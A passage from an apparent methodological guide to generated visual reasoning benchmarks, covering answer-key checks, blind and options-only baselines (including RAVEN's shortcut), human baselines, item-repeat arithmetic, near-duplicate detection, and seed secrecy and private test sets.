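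Other tasks have many right answers, and the scorer has to accept all of them. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing a box onto a target, two different routes can be equally short. *When Does Visual Generation Help Visual Understanding in Unified Multimodal Models?* (2026) uses a solver to discard impossible Sokoban puzzles and find the length of the shortest solution. It then counts any working solution of that length as optimal. *GenPuzzle* (2026) likewise treats the stored picture for its open-ended tasks as one valid solution among several. A scorer can wrongly reject answers that obey every rule, so a builder should read a sample of the answers marked wrong from the strongest model available.

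Multiple-choice items can accidentally have two right answers. If the generator makes a wrong option by rotating a shape a quarter turn, and the shape is a circle, the wrong option looks identical to the right one. Comparing the images of all the options catches this.

A person still has to look at the items. If a bug affects 5 percent of them, a random sample of 60 will miss it about 5 percent of the time. If it affects 1 percent, the same sample will miss it 55 percent of the time, and 300 items are needed to bring that back down to 5 percent. Sampling by template is more efficient, since most bugs are each confined to a single template. With CLEVR's 90 question families, 60 items drawn at random would miss any given family about half the time, while 90 items, one from each family, would cover them all.

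### What a model can answer without the picture

The simplest test for a shortcut is to hide the image. If a model still scores well above chance, it can answer some questions without seeing the image. It may be using general knowledge, a lopsided answer distribution or memory of the items themselves, which a later section discusses.

Testing a question once without its image gives little evidence of whether it needs the image, because random guessing gets a four-option question right a quarter of the time. For *CaptionQA* (2025), a language model answered each question ten times without the image, with the options reordered each time. Random guessing would get at least eight of the ten right on only about one question in 2,400.

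A blind test, which withholds the images, finds only what a model already knows. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) propose a stricter test in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*. They divide the benchmark into five parts, train a language model on the text and answers of four, and test it without images on the fifth, repeating this until each part has been used for testing. The training raised scores on two benchmarks that an ordinary blind test would have passed. On the multiple-choice questions of VSI-Bench, which asks about videos of rooms, the score rose from 25.5 to 39.1 percent. On MMStar, a benchmark curated to require vision, it rose from 24.2 to 29.5 percent.

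Like most generated benchmarks, VSI-Bench builds its questions from templates, which produce regularities that a model can learn. More than half of its counting questions have the answer "2". In CV-Bench, another templated set, books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 depth questions that involve them. When the builder divides the set, questions about the same scene should stay in the same part. Otherwise the model's score also reflects facts about a scene that it learned from the other questions.

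Brown and colleagues tried to repair VSI-Bench by deleting 54 percent of its questions. The score of a model that had trained on similar questions fell from 44.7 to 32.0 percent without the video and from 57.1 to 48.7 percent with it, so the drop was larger without the video. The deletions also changed what the benchmark covers, removing 85.7 percent of the medium questions about relative direction and only 2.3 percent of the easy ones. When a program generates the questions, a better option is to change how it samples answers, make a new set and run the test again.

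Blind baselines are more reliable for a whole set or template than for a single item. In *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had people label 1,000 items from each of three benchmarks by whether they could be answered from the image alone, the text alone, either one, or only both together. Inferring these categories directly from models' scores with parts of the input hidden matched the human labels 41.5 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for random labels. A more elaborate statistical method reached 61.3 percent. A high blind score on one item is therefore a reason to review it rather than delete it automatically.

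### RAVEN and the options that gave themselves away

Answer options can reveal the correct answer even if the question itself does not leak it. The best-known case is RAVEN, a 2019 set of 70,000 generated matrix puzzles. Each puzzle is a three-by-three grid of panels with the last one missing, and the shapes change from left to right according to hidden rules. The model picks the missing panel from eight options, so random guessing scores 12.5 percent on average.

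RAVEN's generator made each wrong option by changing one attribute of the right one. This made the wrong options plausible, but it also meant that the right option had the most in common with the others. Suppose the answer is a large dark triangle, and the wrong options include a small dark triangle, a large light triangle and a large dark square. Most of the options are large, most are dark and most are triangles, so choosing the most common value of each attribute gives the answer without looking at the puzzle.

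Within a year of RAVEN's release, a network called CoPINet scored about 91 percent, compared with 84 percent for people. Hu, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Stratified Rule-Aware Network for Abstract Visual Reasoning*, then trained networks on the eight answer options alone, without the puzzle. An ordinary image network got about 72 percent right. CoPINet got about 94 percent, at least as high as its score with the puzzle included.

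The repaired version, I-RAVEN, builds the answer options by doubling. The generator starts with the correct panel and makes a copy with one attribute changed, such as size. It then copies both panels with a second attribute changed, which makes four, and copies those with a third attribute changed, which makes eight. Each value of a changed attribute now appears in four options, so a majority vote ends in a tie. Networks given only these options scored about 12 and 14 percent, and CoPINet, given the full puzzle, dropped to about 46 percent.

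*Scale-Localized Abstract Reasoning* (Benny, Pekar and Wolf, 2021) introduced RAVEN-FAIR, which makes each new wrong option by altering a randomly chosen option already in the set. This repair is weaker because it leaves some of the cue in place. The set always starts with the correct answer, and options added early tend to end up with more near-copies than later ones.

### TACIT's wrong options and its checks on drawings

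*TACIT Benchmark* (Medeiros, 2026) has 6,000 generated puzzles in ten tasks, including mazes, matrix puzzles, graph coloring and knots. A model can either draw the solution itself or choose among five pictures, where each wrong option again differs from the right answer in exactly one respect.

For the mazes, wrong options that each contain a single fault work well. One path goes through a wall, another jumps between layers where there is no portal, a third breaks off and a fourth ends at the wrong exit. If a model keeps choosing paths that go through walls, the builder learns that it fails to check for walls. The options also include the maze, so a model that picks the right path from the options alone has still had to check the paths.

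The matrix puzzles appear to have the same flaw as RAVEN. Each wrong option has the wrong shape, color, rotation or number of shapes, and the generator cycles through these four kinds of error. With one wrong option of each kind, every attribute of the right answer appears in four of the five options, so a majority vote again finds the answer. Two yes-or-no tasks, on knots and on whether two graphs match, may be even easier to exploit. Their only kind of wrong option is the opposite answer, so if all four wrong options show it, the right one is the odd one out. Medeiros argues that the near-miss design prevents superficial strategies but reports no options-only baseline or model scores. Until someone runs that baseline, multiple-choice scores on these three tasks are weak evidence of reasoning.

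The drawing track avoids the problem because it offers no options. A program checks each drawing by rules specific to the task. For a maze, it finds the blue pixels, works out which cells the path crosses, and tests whether the path starts and ends correctly, stays off the walls and skips no cells. For graph coloring, it reads the color of each node and accepts any coloring in which connected nodes differ and the required number of colors appears. Neither check compares the drawing with a stored solution, so unanticipated valid answers still pass.

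Some of the other checks may reject valid answers. One task shows the front, top and side views of a solid and asks for a drawing of it. The harder levels deliberately include views that fit more than one solid, yet the program requires a near-perfect match with a single reference picture. Another task shows a grid of cells before and after several steps and asks for the rule table that changed it. The program compares every entry with the original table, even though the pictures contain no information about any entry those steps didn't use. Medeiros describes a search for second solutions in the logic grids but not in these two tasks.

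A builder can test a checker by running known cases through it. The checker should accept the stored solution, the same solution drawn with slightly thicker lines, and other valid solutions, and it should reject every wrong option.

### Failing to see and failing to reason

An item with one right answer and no shortcut can still measure the wrong skill. For example, a model may fail a logic puzzle because it misread the grid.

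Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, separated seeing from reasoning by using two steps. First, a model described each picture on its own. Then a model solved the puzzle using both the pictures and the descriptions. Because the model saw only one picture at a time in the first step, its descriptions could not reveal the rule that connects the pictures. The puzzles came from Mini-ARC (a smaller version of ARC), Bongard-LOGO (line drawings that do or don't share a concept) and ACRE (objects that may or may not switch on a light).

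When GPT-4o did both steps, its success rate rose from 8 to 20 percent on Mini-ARC and from 62 to 73 percent on Bongard-LOGO. On ACRE, the much weaker LLaVA-1.5 improved from 22 to 34.5 percent with its own descriptions and to 82.5 percent with GPT-4o's. GPT-4o alone scored 93 percent. Most of the gap between the two models on ACRE therefore came from how well they perceived the images.

The team also read samples of the failed answers and assigned each failure to the first step that went wrong. In the ordinary one-step runs, misread pictures accounted for 39 of 44 failures on Mini-ARC and 32 of 38 on each of the other two sets. This method tends to overstate the role of vision, since a model that misreads a picture might have failed at the reasoning anyway. The Mini-ARC counts suggest that this happened. Adding descriptions cut perception failures from 39 to 24, but reasoning failures rose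 from 5 to 13, so the model solved only seven more puzzles. These models are old and the proportions may be quite different for current ones, but the same method can be used on them.

A generator already stores each scene in symbolic form, so testers can also give the scene to the model as text, which allows a more direct comparison. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, presented 480 grid puzzles as both text and images. OpenAI's o3 solved 77.1 percent with the grids as numbers and 5.6 percent with the grids as images. People, who saw images, solved 73.0 percent. In the image runs, the models often produced the intended rule but the wrong grid.

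The text version, though, adds cues that the picture lacks, so it doesn't test reasoning alone. For a puzzle about removing the top and bottom objects, Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed a rule that sorted the shapes by size and then by the code numbers of their colors. Those numbers were arbitrary labels that nobody looking at the picture could have used.

*StateSight* (Lin, 2026) applies the same distinction to newer models. It has 900 generated items, 300 for each of three tasks in which a model must work out a structure from a clean drawing. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

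| Task | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfolded cube: which face will be opposite the marked one? | 59.3 | 53.3 | 80.8 |
| Block tower: how many cubes, including hidden ones? | 33.3 | 18.7 | 68.8 |
| Grid: how many connected gray regions? | 28.3 | 7.3 | 64.3 |

Lin then asked both models to write out their work on 30 items per task and sorted the 180 responses, partly by automatic coding. Of the 116 wrong ones, 72 misread or wrongly reconstructed the picture and 41 used a faulty procedure. In the tower task, the models often left out the hidden cubes that hold up the visible ones. In the grid task, they sometimes stated correctly that diagonal contact doesn't count but then merged or split regions wrongly.

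Both models ran with reasoning turned off, and GPT-5.5 ran at low image detail, which shrinks the picture before the model processes it, so the scores are not the best these models can do. The low-detail setting may have caused some of GPT-5.5's misreadings. A builder can check by running the same items at several image sizes and adding control questions such as "What color is the cell in row 3, column 2?" If the model gets the controls wrong, the item is still testing only legibility.

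### Testing people

A human baseline is the score people get on the same items as the models. It shows that people can read and solve the items, and it provides a comparison for the models' scores. The strength of this evidence depends on both the number of items and the number of people tested.

An early estimate of human accuracy on ARC was 83.8 percent, based on 40 tasks. *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024) tested 1,729 people on all 800 public tasks, with 10 to 12 people per task and three attempts each. Average accuracy was 76.2 percent on the training tasks, which included the earlier 40, and 64.2 percent on the harder evaluation tasks.

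The share of people who solved a task varied widely across tasks, with a standard deviation of about 22 points. With that much spread, an average has a margin of error of about 10 points either way for 20 items, 7 for 40 and 2 for 400. The early estimate was 7.6 points too high, about the error expected from 40 tasks. Adding people would narrow these margins only partly, because the items differ in difficulty. A reasonable plan for a new generator is 200 items spread over all its templates and difficulty levels, with ten people answering each item. This gives a margin of about 3 points and takes 100 people if each answers 20 items.

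Testing each item on ten people is also enough to flag a suspicious item, but not to justify deleting it. LeGris and colleagues found ten tasks that nobody solved. If one person in five can solve a task, all ten people will fail it about 11 percent of the time, so an unsolved item needs inspection first.

Test conditions can affect the result as much as the sample does. People solved 47.8 percent of the evaluation tasks on the first attempt and 64.2 percent within three, so the first figure is the right comparison for a model given one attempt. About a quarter of the participants on these tasks quit early. The three-attempt average would have been 55.9 percent if they had failed every task they left unfinished, and 68.9 percent if they had solved them all.

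Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, recommend giving people and models matching trials, running a small pilot first, shuffling the order and reporting how much people differ. They also warn that a task that relies on memory can understate people's ability. StateSight's human scores may have this problem, because the 30 participants could not use scratch paper while they counted regions in a ten-by-ten grid. The participants also answered only 20 items per task, while the models answered 300. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, calls for the number of participants, their qualifications and how the researchers recruited them. These details would be just as useful here.

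People's answers are also a last check on the answer key. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2026) had 117 people answer items from nine text benchmarks, and on average they agreed with the official answers only 69.7 percent of the time. Those benchmarks cover matters of judgment such as irony and morality. A question about colored blocks leaves less room for dispute, but people can still disagree about words like "behind" and "touching". If eight out of ten people give the same answer and the generator gives another, the definition or the code is probably wrong.

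A low score is hard to interpret without a human baseline. TACIT has none, and its easy, medium and hard levels reflect its author's judgment of the settings. If a model fails most of the hard knot puzzles, the puzzles may be too difficult for the model, or the crossings may be too small for anyone to follow.

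## Calculating how often a generated item will repeat

A generator that keeps producing the same items gives little protection against leakage, even if the items are correct and legible, because a model may have been trained on them in data generated from other seeds. Some generators can make so many different items that a repeat is practically impossible. Builders usually claim this of their own generator, but it is not always true, and it can be checked with fairly simple arithmetic.

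### A bound of one in a thousand

Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025) give the fullest version of the argument in *BeyondBench*, a text benchmark that generates 44 kinds of problem, from adding lists of numbers to Sudoku. For each kind, they count more than 10¹⁵ combinations of settings and seed, and they assume that a training corpus holds fewer than 10¹² items. Dividing the corpus size by the number of combinations gives a chance below 10⁻³ that a new test item is already in the corpus. This overstates the chance in one respect, because it treats every item in the corpus as if it came from the same generator.

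But 10¹⁵ is a count of inputs, and many inputs can give the same item. A generator that simulates a coin flip has two possible items, however many seeds it accepts. BeyondBench has the same problem with Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between three pegs. The main text gives a count of more than 10¹⁸ instances for this task, but an appendix gives "over 288" formulations, based on the options for number of disks, peg labels and notation. Srivastava and colleagues test most models on 1,000 items per task variation. If 288 is about right, at least 712 of those 1,000 repeat an earlier one. The N-Queens puzzle asks for a placement of queens that don't attack each other. The appendix's procedure writes the prompt from the board size alone, so sizes 4 to 12 give only nine different prompts unless the optional starting constraints mentioned in the main text are added.

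If each item has at most a 10⁻³ chance of having leaked, the expected number of leaked items in a 1,000-item test is at most one, and the chance of at least one is at most 63 percent. One leaked item can raise the score by at most 0.1 percentage points. The bound is weaker for the four tasks that use only a pair of numbers, for which the paper's table gives about 10¹² problems. With a corpus of 10¹² items, the bound for these tasks is 10¹²/10¹² = 1, which is true of any probability.

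### Some items are likelier than others

If a generator favors some items, it will repeat itself more often than the number of distinct items suggests. If *p*ₓ is the probability of drawing item *x*, the chance that two independent draws coincide is the sum of *p*ₓ² over all items. *Succinct Coverage Oracles* (2009), a paper on data structures, uses the fact that this sum is smallest when all items are equally likely. Estimating the chance as 1 divided by the number of distinct items therefore gives the lowest possible value. A more accurate measure of the generator's variety is its effective size, which is 1 divided by the sum. This is the number of equally likely items that would produce the same rate of repeats.

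BeyondBench's comparison task shows how large the difference can be. The task is to determine which of two whole numbers is greater, or whether they are equal. The widest range, from minus one million to one million, gives about four trillion pairs. The generator makes the numbers equal a third of the time to balance the answers, but only about two million pairs are equal, so the effective size is about 18 million. Six million practice items would include about 63 percent of the equal pairs in a new test, or 21 percent of all its items. Dividing six million by four trillion would give an estimate of fewer than two repeats per million test items.

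Balancing answers can do more harm in a visual benchmark than in a test of whether two numbers are equal, where a model hardly needs memory to answer. Suppose a generator draws only circles, asks how many there are, and makes the answers 0 to 4 equally common. A fifth of its items will then be the same blank image.

BeyondBench gives a formula in an appendix that allows for uneven probabilities. If *q* is the probability that one training draw hits any test item, the chance of at least one hit in *N* draws is 1 − (1 − *q*)ᴺ, or about 1 − e^(−*qN*). Srivastava and colleagues warn there that popular and duplicated items usually make *q* larger than the uniform estimate.

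The chance of a repeat also depends on what is being compared. *DyCodeEval* (Chen, Pusarla and Ray, 2025) rewrites programming problems by choosing one of 50 scenarios, such as banking, and one of 50 contexts within it, which gives 2,500 combinations per problem. If all are equally likely, a particular combination has about a 4 percent chance of coming up again in the next 100 draws. The chance that some two of 100 draws match is about 86 percent, because 100 draws contain 4,950 pairs. The 4 percent figure applies to comparing a single test item with a training set, and the 86 percent figure applies to duplicates within one set. A language model also rewords each problem, so identical text is rarer than these figures suggest. The paper's proof gives the correct formula for a single item, but the theorem as printed gives the complement of the right bound.

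### Collision rate and repeat trials

In their survey of contamination defenses, Chen and colleagues propose two measures for whole test sets. The collision rate is the average share of items that two independently generated sets have in common. Repeat trials is the average number of new sets one must generate before every item in an existing set has reappeared.

```
collision rate = average over i ≠ j of |Dᵢ ∩ Dⱼ| / |D|

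repeat trials  = average over i of the smallest k
                 for which D₁ ∪ D₂ ∪ … ∪ Dₖ contains Dᵢ
```

Dᵢ is the *i*th generated set, |D| is the number of items in a set, ∩ gives the items two sets share, and ∪ combines the items of several sets. The *k* sets in the second formula have to be new draws, because if Dᵢ were one of them, their union would contain every item in Dᵢ.

Both measures can make a generator look safer than it is. The collision rate compares two test sets, but a developer's training data may be thousands of times larger. Repeat trials counts until the last item leaks, and most items leak long before that.

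### One circle or three

Kumar's ShapeCodeBench, where the model writes the program that draws a given picture, is simple enough that its repeat rate can be calculated by hand. Scenes in its easy tier have one to three shapes, all entirely within the canvas, which is 512 pixels on each side. A filled circle has a radius from 64 to 160 pixels, and its center must be at least one radius from each edge. A circle of radius 64 can have its center at 384 × 384 positions, and one of radius 160 at 192 × 192. Adding up the positions for all 97 radii gives 8,349,760 different circles.

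Suppose a developer trains a model on ten million easy scenes generated from new seeds. Assume that scenes with one, two and three shapes are equally common, that the four kinds of shape are equally common, and that every legal combination of numbers is equally likely. About 833,000 of the training scenes will then contain one filled circle and nothing else. The chance that a new one-circle test scene matches one of these is 1 − e^(−833,000/8,350,000), or 9.5 percent.

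| Test scene | Distinct versions | Training scenes of this kind | Chance of an exact repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| One filled circle | 8.3 million | 833,000 | 9.5% |
| One filled square | 16 million | 833,000 | 5.2% |
| One hollow circle | 42 million | 833,000 | 2.0% |
| One hollow square | 78 million | 833,000 | 1.1% |
| Two filled circles | About 10¹³ | 208,000 | Below one in ten million |
| Three filled circles | Up to 10²⁰ | 52,000 | Below one in a trillion |

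The last row holds even if the limit on overlapping shapes excludes 99.9 percent of three-circle scenes. With the same settings, a generator can produce some scenes that repeat often and others that practically never do. In a new easy tier of 50 items, the expected number of exact repeats is about 0.7, nearly all of them in single-shape scenes. Requiring at least two shapes per scene would remove the problem.

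The chance of a repeat depends somewhat on how the generator picks circles. If it chose the radius first and then a center that fits, each large circle would come up more often than each small one, and the chance for one filled circle would rise from 9.5 to about 11 percent. The practice data must also use different seeds from the test set. Kumar's frozen set uses seeds 0 to 49 in each tier, so a developer who makes practice scenes by counting seeds up from 0 will reproduce all 150 test items.

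For sets of 1,000 one-circle scenes, the collision rate is only 0.012 percent, and the number of repeat trials is about 62,500. But after 8,350 such sets, 63 percent of the scenes in an existing set have already appeared.

These percentages are upper limits on what exact memorization can add to a score, because a model may need to see a scene more than once to reproduce its answer, as Schaeffer and colleagues' experiments suggest.

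Most generators are too complicated for this calculation, but a builder can measure the rate by generating a million scene descriptions, putting the shapes in each into a standard order, and counting the pairs that match. A million scenes make about 5 × 10¹¹ pairs, and the share that match estimates the sum of squared probabilities. Under the assumptions above, the easy tier would yield about 765 matching pairs, for an effective size of roughly 650 million. This combined figure doesn't show how the rate differs between scenes with one shape and scenes with three, so the builder should report the count separately for each template and number of objects. If no pairs match, the builder can conclude only that the effective size is probably above 170 billion.

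### Scenes that are almost the same

Two images that differ by one pixel may be practically identical as tasks. In the example above, 93 percent of one-circle test scenes would have a training scene whose center coordinates and radius are all within one pixel. Copying that scene's answer would usually fail on exact match but would score at least about 0.96 on foreground overlap. It would also correctly answer a question such as "Is the shape a circle or a square?" With three circles, the chance of a close match stays below one in ten thousand, even if every coordinate and radius may differ by up to three pixels.

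For text, Chen and colleagues count an item as contaminated if the training data contained a lightly reworded version, though they note that this is disputed. Two generated image items can reasonably be counted as repeats if the stored answer to one would earn credit on the other. A builder can apply this test to a whole benchmark by finding the closest training scene for each test item, submitting that scene's answer, and running the normal scorer. The result is the score a model could get by recalling the training scenes perfectly, without reading the details of the new pictures.

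The best way to find the closest scene is to compare scene parameters, since the generator already has them. The code pairs up shapes of the same kind to minimize the differences between them, then records the largest remaining difference. Comparing the lists in their original order would miss scenes that list the same shapes in a different order.

Comparing parameters can also reveal matches that comparing images misses. *TraversalBench* (Petrova, Chen and Soljačić, 2026) asks models to follow a winding line and name the markers along it. It contains 6,192 plain items and 6,200 with distracting lines added to existing paths. The added lines don't change the path to be followed. An image comparison might treat a plain item and its distracting version as different, but their path coordinates are the same. If a builder published one and kept the other private, the private item would be only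 partly new.

### Hashes and embeddings

Parameters are not available for images from an unknown source, so the comparison has to use the images themselves. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) describes a standard perceptual hash. It converts the image to grayscale, shrinks it to 32 by 32 pixels, and expresses it as a mixture of coarse and fine wave patterns. It then keeps the 64 coarsest patterns and records whether the strength of each is above or below the median, which gives 64 bits. Two images count as duplicates if their hashes differ in at most two bits.

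On a 512-pixel canvas, each pixel of the shrunken image represents a 16-by-16 block. Moving a circle by one pixel therefore changes few or no bits of the hash, which is useful for finding near-duplicates. But thickening a hollow circle's line from four pixels to five may also change no bits, even though it changes the correct program. Hashes can also miss copies. *MONET* (2026), which describes a large image dataset, reports that flipped or cropped copies can differ from the original in as many bits as unrelated images do, so no threshold reliably separates the two.

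An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from an image, so that similar images get similar lists. People usually compare two lists by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction. MONET used a network trained to recognize altered copies, and its similarity scores stayed high even after flips and crops.

Embeddings can fail to distinguish generated puzzles, which often share a layout. *VisualSphinx* (2025) shows two logic puzzles whose embeddings are less than 10⁻⁴ apart although they have different rules and answers. *VisualSphinx* therefore removes duplicates among the written rules before drawing any pictures.

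### Choosing a threshold

Published thresholds are a poor guide because they depend on the images and on whether missed duplicates or false matches are worse. MONET and *FineVision* (2025) used the same kind of copy-detection network, but MONET removed images at a similarity of 0.75 or more, while *FineVision*, which compared training images with 66 VLM benchmarks, used 0.95 to limit false matches. For charts, *ViCo* (2026) removed a training image if any of three checks found a match: an identical file, a perceptual hash within four bits, or a similarity of at least 0.88 from CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions.

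A builder with a generator can calibrate the threshold by easily making pairs whose true relation is known. Some pairs should differ by a shift of one, three or ten pixels, others by a changed color or a missing shape, and others should be unrelated scenes. The scorer then determines which pairs count as the same task. A reasonable threshold catches, say, 95 percent of the same-task pairs, and the builder should report how many of the other pairs it catches by mistake.

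Comparing 1,000 test items with ten million training images takes ten billion comparisons, so even a false-match rate of one in a million would give 10,000 wrong matches. To filter out false matches, *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of scanned documents, uses embeddings only to find candidate pairs, then checks each pair with two other methods, one comparing the page images and the other the recognized text. For generated scenes, the second check can be the parameter comparison whenever both descriptions exist.

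If two items within a test set match, the builder can discard one and draw another. If a test item matches practice data, it is better to report the score with and without that item, since a loose threshold will also flag scenes that only require the same skill. Srivastava and colleagues regard learning a general strategy from similar problems as legitimate, and a duplicate check can't distinguish such learning from recall.

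## Releasing seeds and keeping test sets private

A generator that almost never repeats itself gives no protection against leakage if a model developer can run it with the test's seeds. A benchmark builder can release or withhold the generator's code, the seeds, the images and the answers, but releasing some of these can reveal the others. For example, anyone with the code and the seeds can make the images and the answers.

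| | Everything public, sets renewed | Code public, seeds secret | Everything private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can outsiders check the generator for faults? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Can outsiders rebuild the test? | Yes | Once the builder reveals the seeds | No |
| Can a developer train on the exact items? | Yes, until the next set | Only if seeds or images leak | Only if items leak |
| Can a developer practice on similar items? | Yes | Yes | Only by imitating the generator |

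ShapeCodeBench publishes the seeds for its frozen test set, and evaluators who want uncontaminated items generate them from new seeds. Kumar asks developers who train on generated scenes to use other seeds and leave the frozen set for testing, but nothing enforces this.

Generating new test sets also lets the evaluator pick lucky seeds. Suppose a model gets half of all possible items right. Its score on a random set of 150 will typically be off by about 4 percentage points, so a developer who generates 100 sets and reports only the best score can expect to report about 60 percent. That score is misleading even though every item in the set is new to the model. The evaluator can prevent this by announcing in advance how the seeds will be chosen, such as from next week's lottery numbers.

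Microsoft kept a 2024 benchmark of spatial reasoning, visual prompting, object recognition and object detection fully private. Microsoft's *A Dynamic Benchmark for Image Understanding* argues that the results "can't be due to memorization" because the data is generated and non-public. This is true of the exact items while they stay secret, but a model may still have trained on similar ones. Keeping the data private also prevents outsiders from checking the answer key.

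For a leaderboard, publishing the code and hiding the seeds is usually the best compromise. Outsiders can look for bugs and run shortcut tests on sets they generate themselves, without seeing the real test set. This only works if nobody can guess the seeds.

### Choosing secret seeds and proving they didn't change

Small seeds are easy to guess. ShapeCodeBench generates at least 150 scenes a second, so one machine can make the scenes for every seed below one million, in all three tiers, in under six hours. A developer who trains on all of them has trained on every scene in any test with seeds in that range, without knowing which seeds the builder used. Consecutive seeds are worse, because a developer who gets hold of one test image and finds the seed that produces it can generate the rest of the test from the neighboring seeds.

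Some random-number libraries accept only 32-bit seeds, which have about 4.3 billion possible values. At the same speed, 1,000 machines could try them all in eight hours per tier. Searching all 128-bit seeds is not feasible on any hardware.

The builder can therefore draw one secret master number of 128 random bits and compute the rest from it with SHA-256, a standard hash function that turns any data into a number of fixed length. The same data always gives the same number, and a tiny change gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to work backward from the number to the data, or to find two inputs that give the same number.

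```
item seed  = SHA-256(master number, tier, item number)
commitment = SHA-256(master number, code version,
                     scorer version, items per tier)
```

The builder publishes the commitment before testing any model and keeps the master number secret until the set is retired. Once the builder publishes the number, anyone can recompute the commitment, regenerate the images and score the saved responses again. If the builder had replaced the number after seeing some results, the recomputed hash would not match the published one.

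A matching hash doesn't prove that the seeds stayed secret, or that the builder didn't try many master numbers and commit to a favorable one. If the item-seed formula also uses a lottery number drawn after the commitment, it prevents this selection because the builder can't know the items in advance. A builder could also publish 20 commitments and later reveal only the most convenient one, so outsiders need a complete list of commitments.

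The committed data must contain something nobody can guess. If it is only the line "seeds 1000 to 1049", an outsider can hash likely ranges until one matches. Publishing a separate hash for each image, as Kumar does for his public set, is also unsafe for a secret set. At 150 images a second, an outsider could draw and hash all 8.3 million possible scenes containing one filled circle in about 15 hours, and a match with a published hash would reveal that image's answer even if the seed stayed secret.

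### Testing through a company's interface

A hand-made benchmark depends more on secrecy than a program-generated one because its items take more work to replace. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a successor to the ARC grid puzzles, made up of 135 small turn-based games. The player gets no instructions and has to work out each game's goal by trying things. The foundation set up a game studio to make the games and had ten people test each one.

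The public set has 25 games that show the format. Another 55 are semi-private and are for testing companies' models through an external interface. The last 55 are fully private. The foundation uses them for its competition and gives them to very few partners.

The semi-private set exists because testing a closed model means sending the items to its developer's servers. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that the 120 semi-private tasks in the previous version, ARC-AGI-2, carry some risk of leakage for this reason. It calls the 120 private tasks only "theoretically free from leakage". This kind of exposure is common. Angulo and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers exposed 4.7 million samples from 263 datasets by testing closed models through web interfaces.

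A company can promise not to store the items or train on them, but outsiders can't easily check. Because new items are easy to generate, the benchmark's builder can treat a set as public once it has passed through a company's interface and make a new one for the next round. Each round should use the same set for all models, since otherwise some will get easier items by luck.

The private games in *ARC-AGI-3* are also deliberately harder than the public ones and use many rules that the public games don't show. The foundation never puts public-set scores on its official leaderboard. To show why, it released a program that scores 100 percent on the public games by replaying human moves.

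It also hired researchers to write harnesses, which are software that guides a model through a task. The harnesses were developed using three public games and then tested on the full public set. With a harness from Duke, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of one game but stayed at 0 on another. A harness designed around known games could therefore produce a very high score on one task without improving the score on another.

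New seeds can't create this kind of difference, because the generator uses the same templates for every seed. A builder who wants something closer to *ARC-AGI-3*'s private set also has to hold back some templates or kinds of object, but outsiders then can't check the hidden part of the code until the builder retires the set.

### Learning from the score alone

A secret test can also leak through its scores. A developer who submits many versions of a system and keeps whichever scores best will gradually fit the system to the test without seeing any of its items. If 10,000 systems each have a 50 percent chance of answering each of 150 items correctly, and their errors are independent, the best will score about 66 percent by chance alone.

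ARC may have had this problem. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports that four years of competitions produced about 10,000 evaluations on ARC's private tasks, and that ARC's creators suspected overfitting. The 2025 competition drew 15,154 entries, according to Chollet and colleagues. The competition used the semi-private tasks for the running leaderboard and the private ones for the final scores, so entrants couldn't tune their systems to the scores that decided the prizes.

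McGregor and colleagues' system, BenchRisk, rates how well a benchmark guards against 57 ways of misleading its users. One of these is letting developers run the test as often as they like, which BenchRisk scores as a risk of 0.8 out of 1. Restricting on-demand evaluation lowers the score to 0.24.

The private version of ARC scored 52 out of 100 for longevity, or how well a benchmark holds up over time, and the public version scored 9. These scores are expert judgments about precautions, not measurements of how long a benchmark stayed useful. McGregor and colleagues compared longevity scores with how fast models improved on seven benchmarks, but they say the sample is far too small to draw conclusions.

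BenchRisk also acknowledges a conflict between longevity and openness. Researchers need public items to reproduce results and study errors, but several of BenchRisk's precautions keep items private. A generator reduces this conflict because the builder can publish each old test set in full when a new one replaces it.

### Do private sets last longer?

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, tested whether private benchmarks saturate more slowly than public ones. They call a benchmark saturated when its scores no longer reliably separate the best models. They compared the top five scores on each of 60 text benchmarks and found high or very high saturation on 29. They found no meaningful difference between public and private benchmarks, and they advise builders not to rely on private test sets alone.

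But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Even the best possible result for privacy, with none of the four saturated, would have been weak evidence, because it would have about a 7 percent chance of occurring if private benchmarks saturated at the same rate as the whole group. The study therefore can't rule out a sizable benefit from privacy. It also doesn't measure leakage, since a benchmark can saturate because models have learned the skill, which privacy can't prevent.

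Akhtar and colleagues found that age and test size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. The effect of size is partly built into their index, which compares the gap between the first and fifth models with the expected error:

```
index = exp(−(gap / standard error)²)
```

An index near 1 means that the gap between the top scores is small compared with the error. With top scores of 90 and 88 percent, the index is 0.98 for a test of 100 items and 0.82 for one of 10,000, because the study's formula gives the larger test a smaller error. Larger tests separate models better, and a generator can produce extra items with little effort, but the study doesn't show that larger tests slow models' progress toward the ceiling.

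In a study by Akhtar and colleagues, the 14 benchmarks built from templates did not differ significantly in saturation from the other 46. Fully synthetic benchmarks had low saturation, but they were also recent. Akhtar and colleagues recommend refreshing benchmarks regularly, rotating hidden subsets and deciding in advance when to retire a benchmark. These recommendations suit generators well, although the study includes no image benchmarks.

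### Keeping answers out of reach during a run

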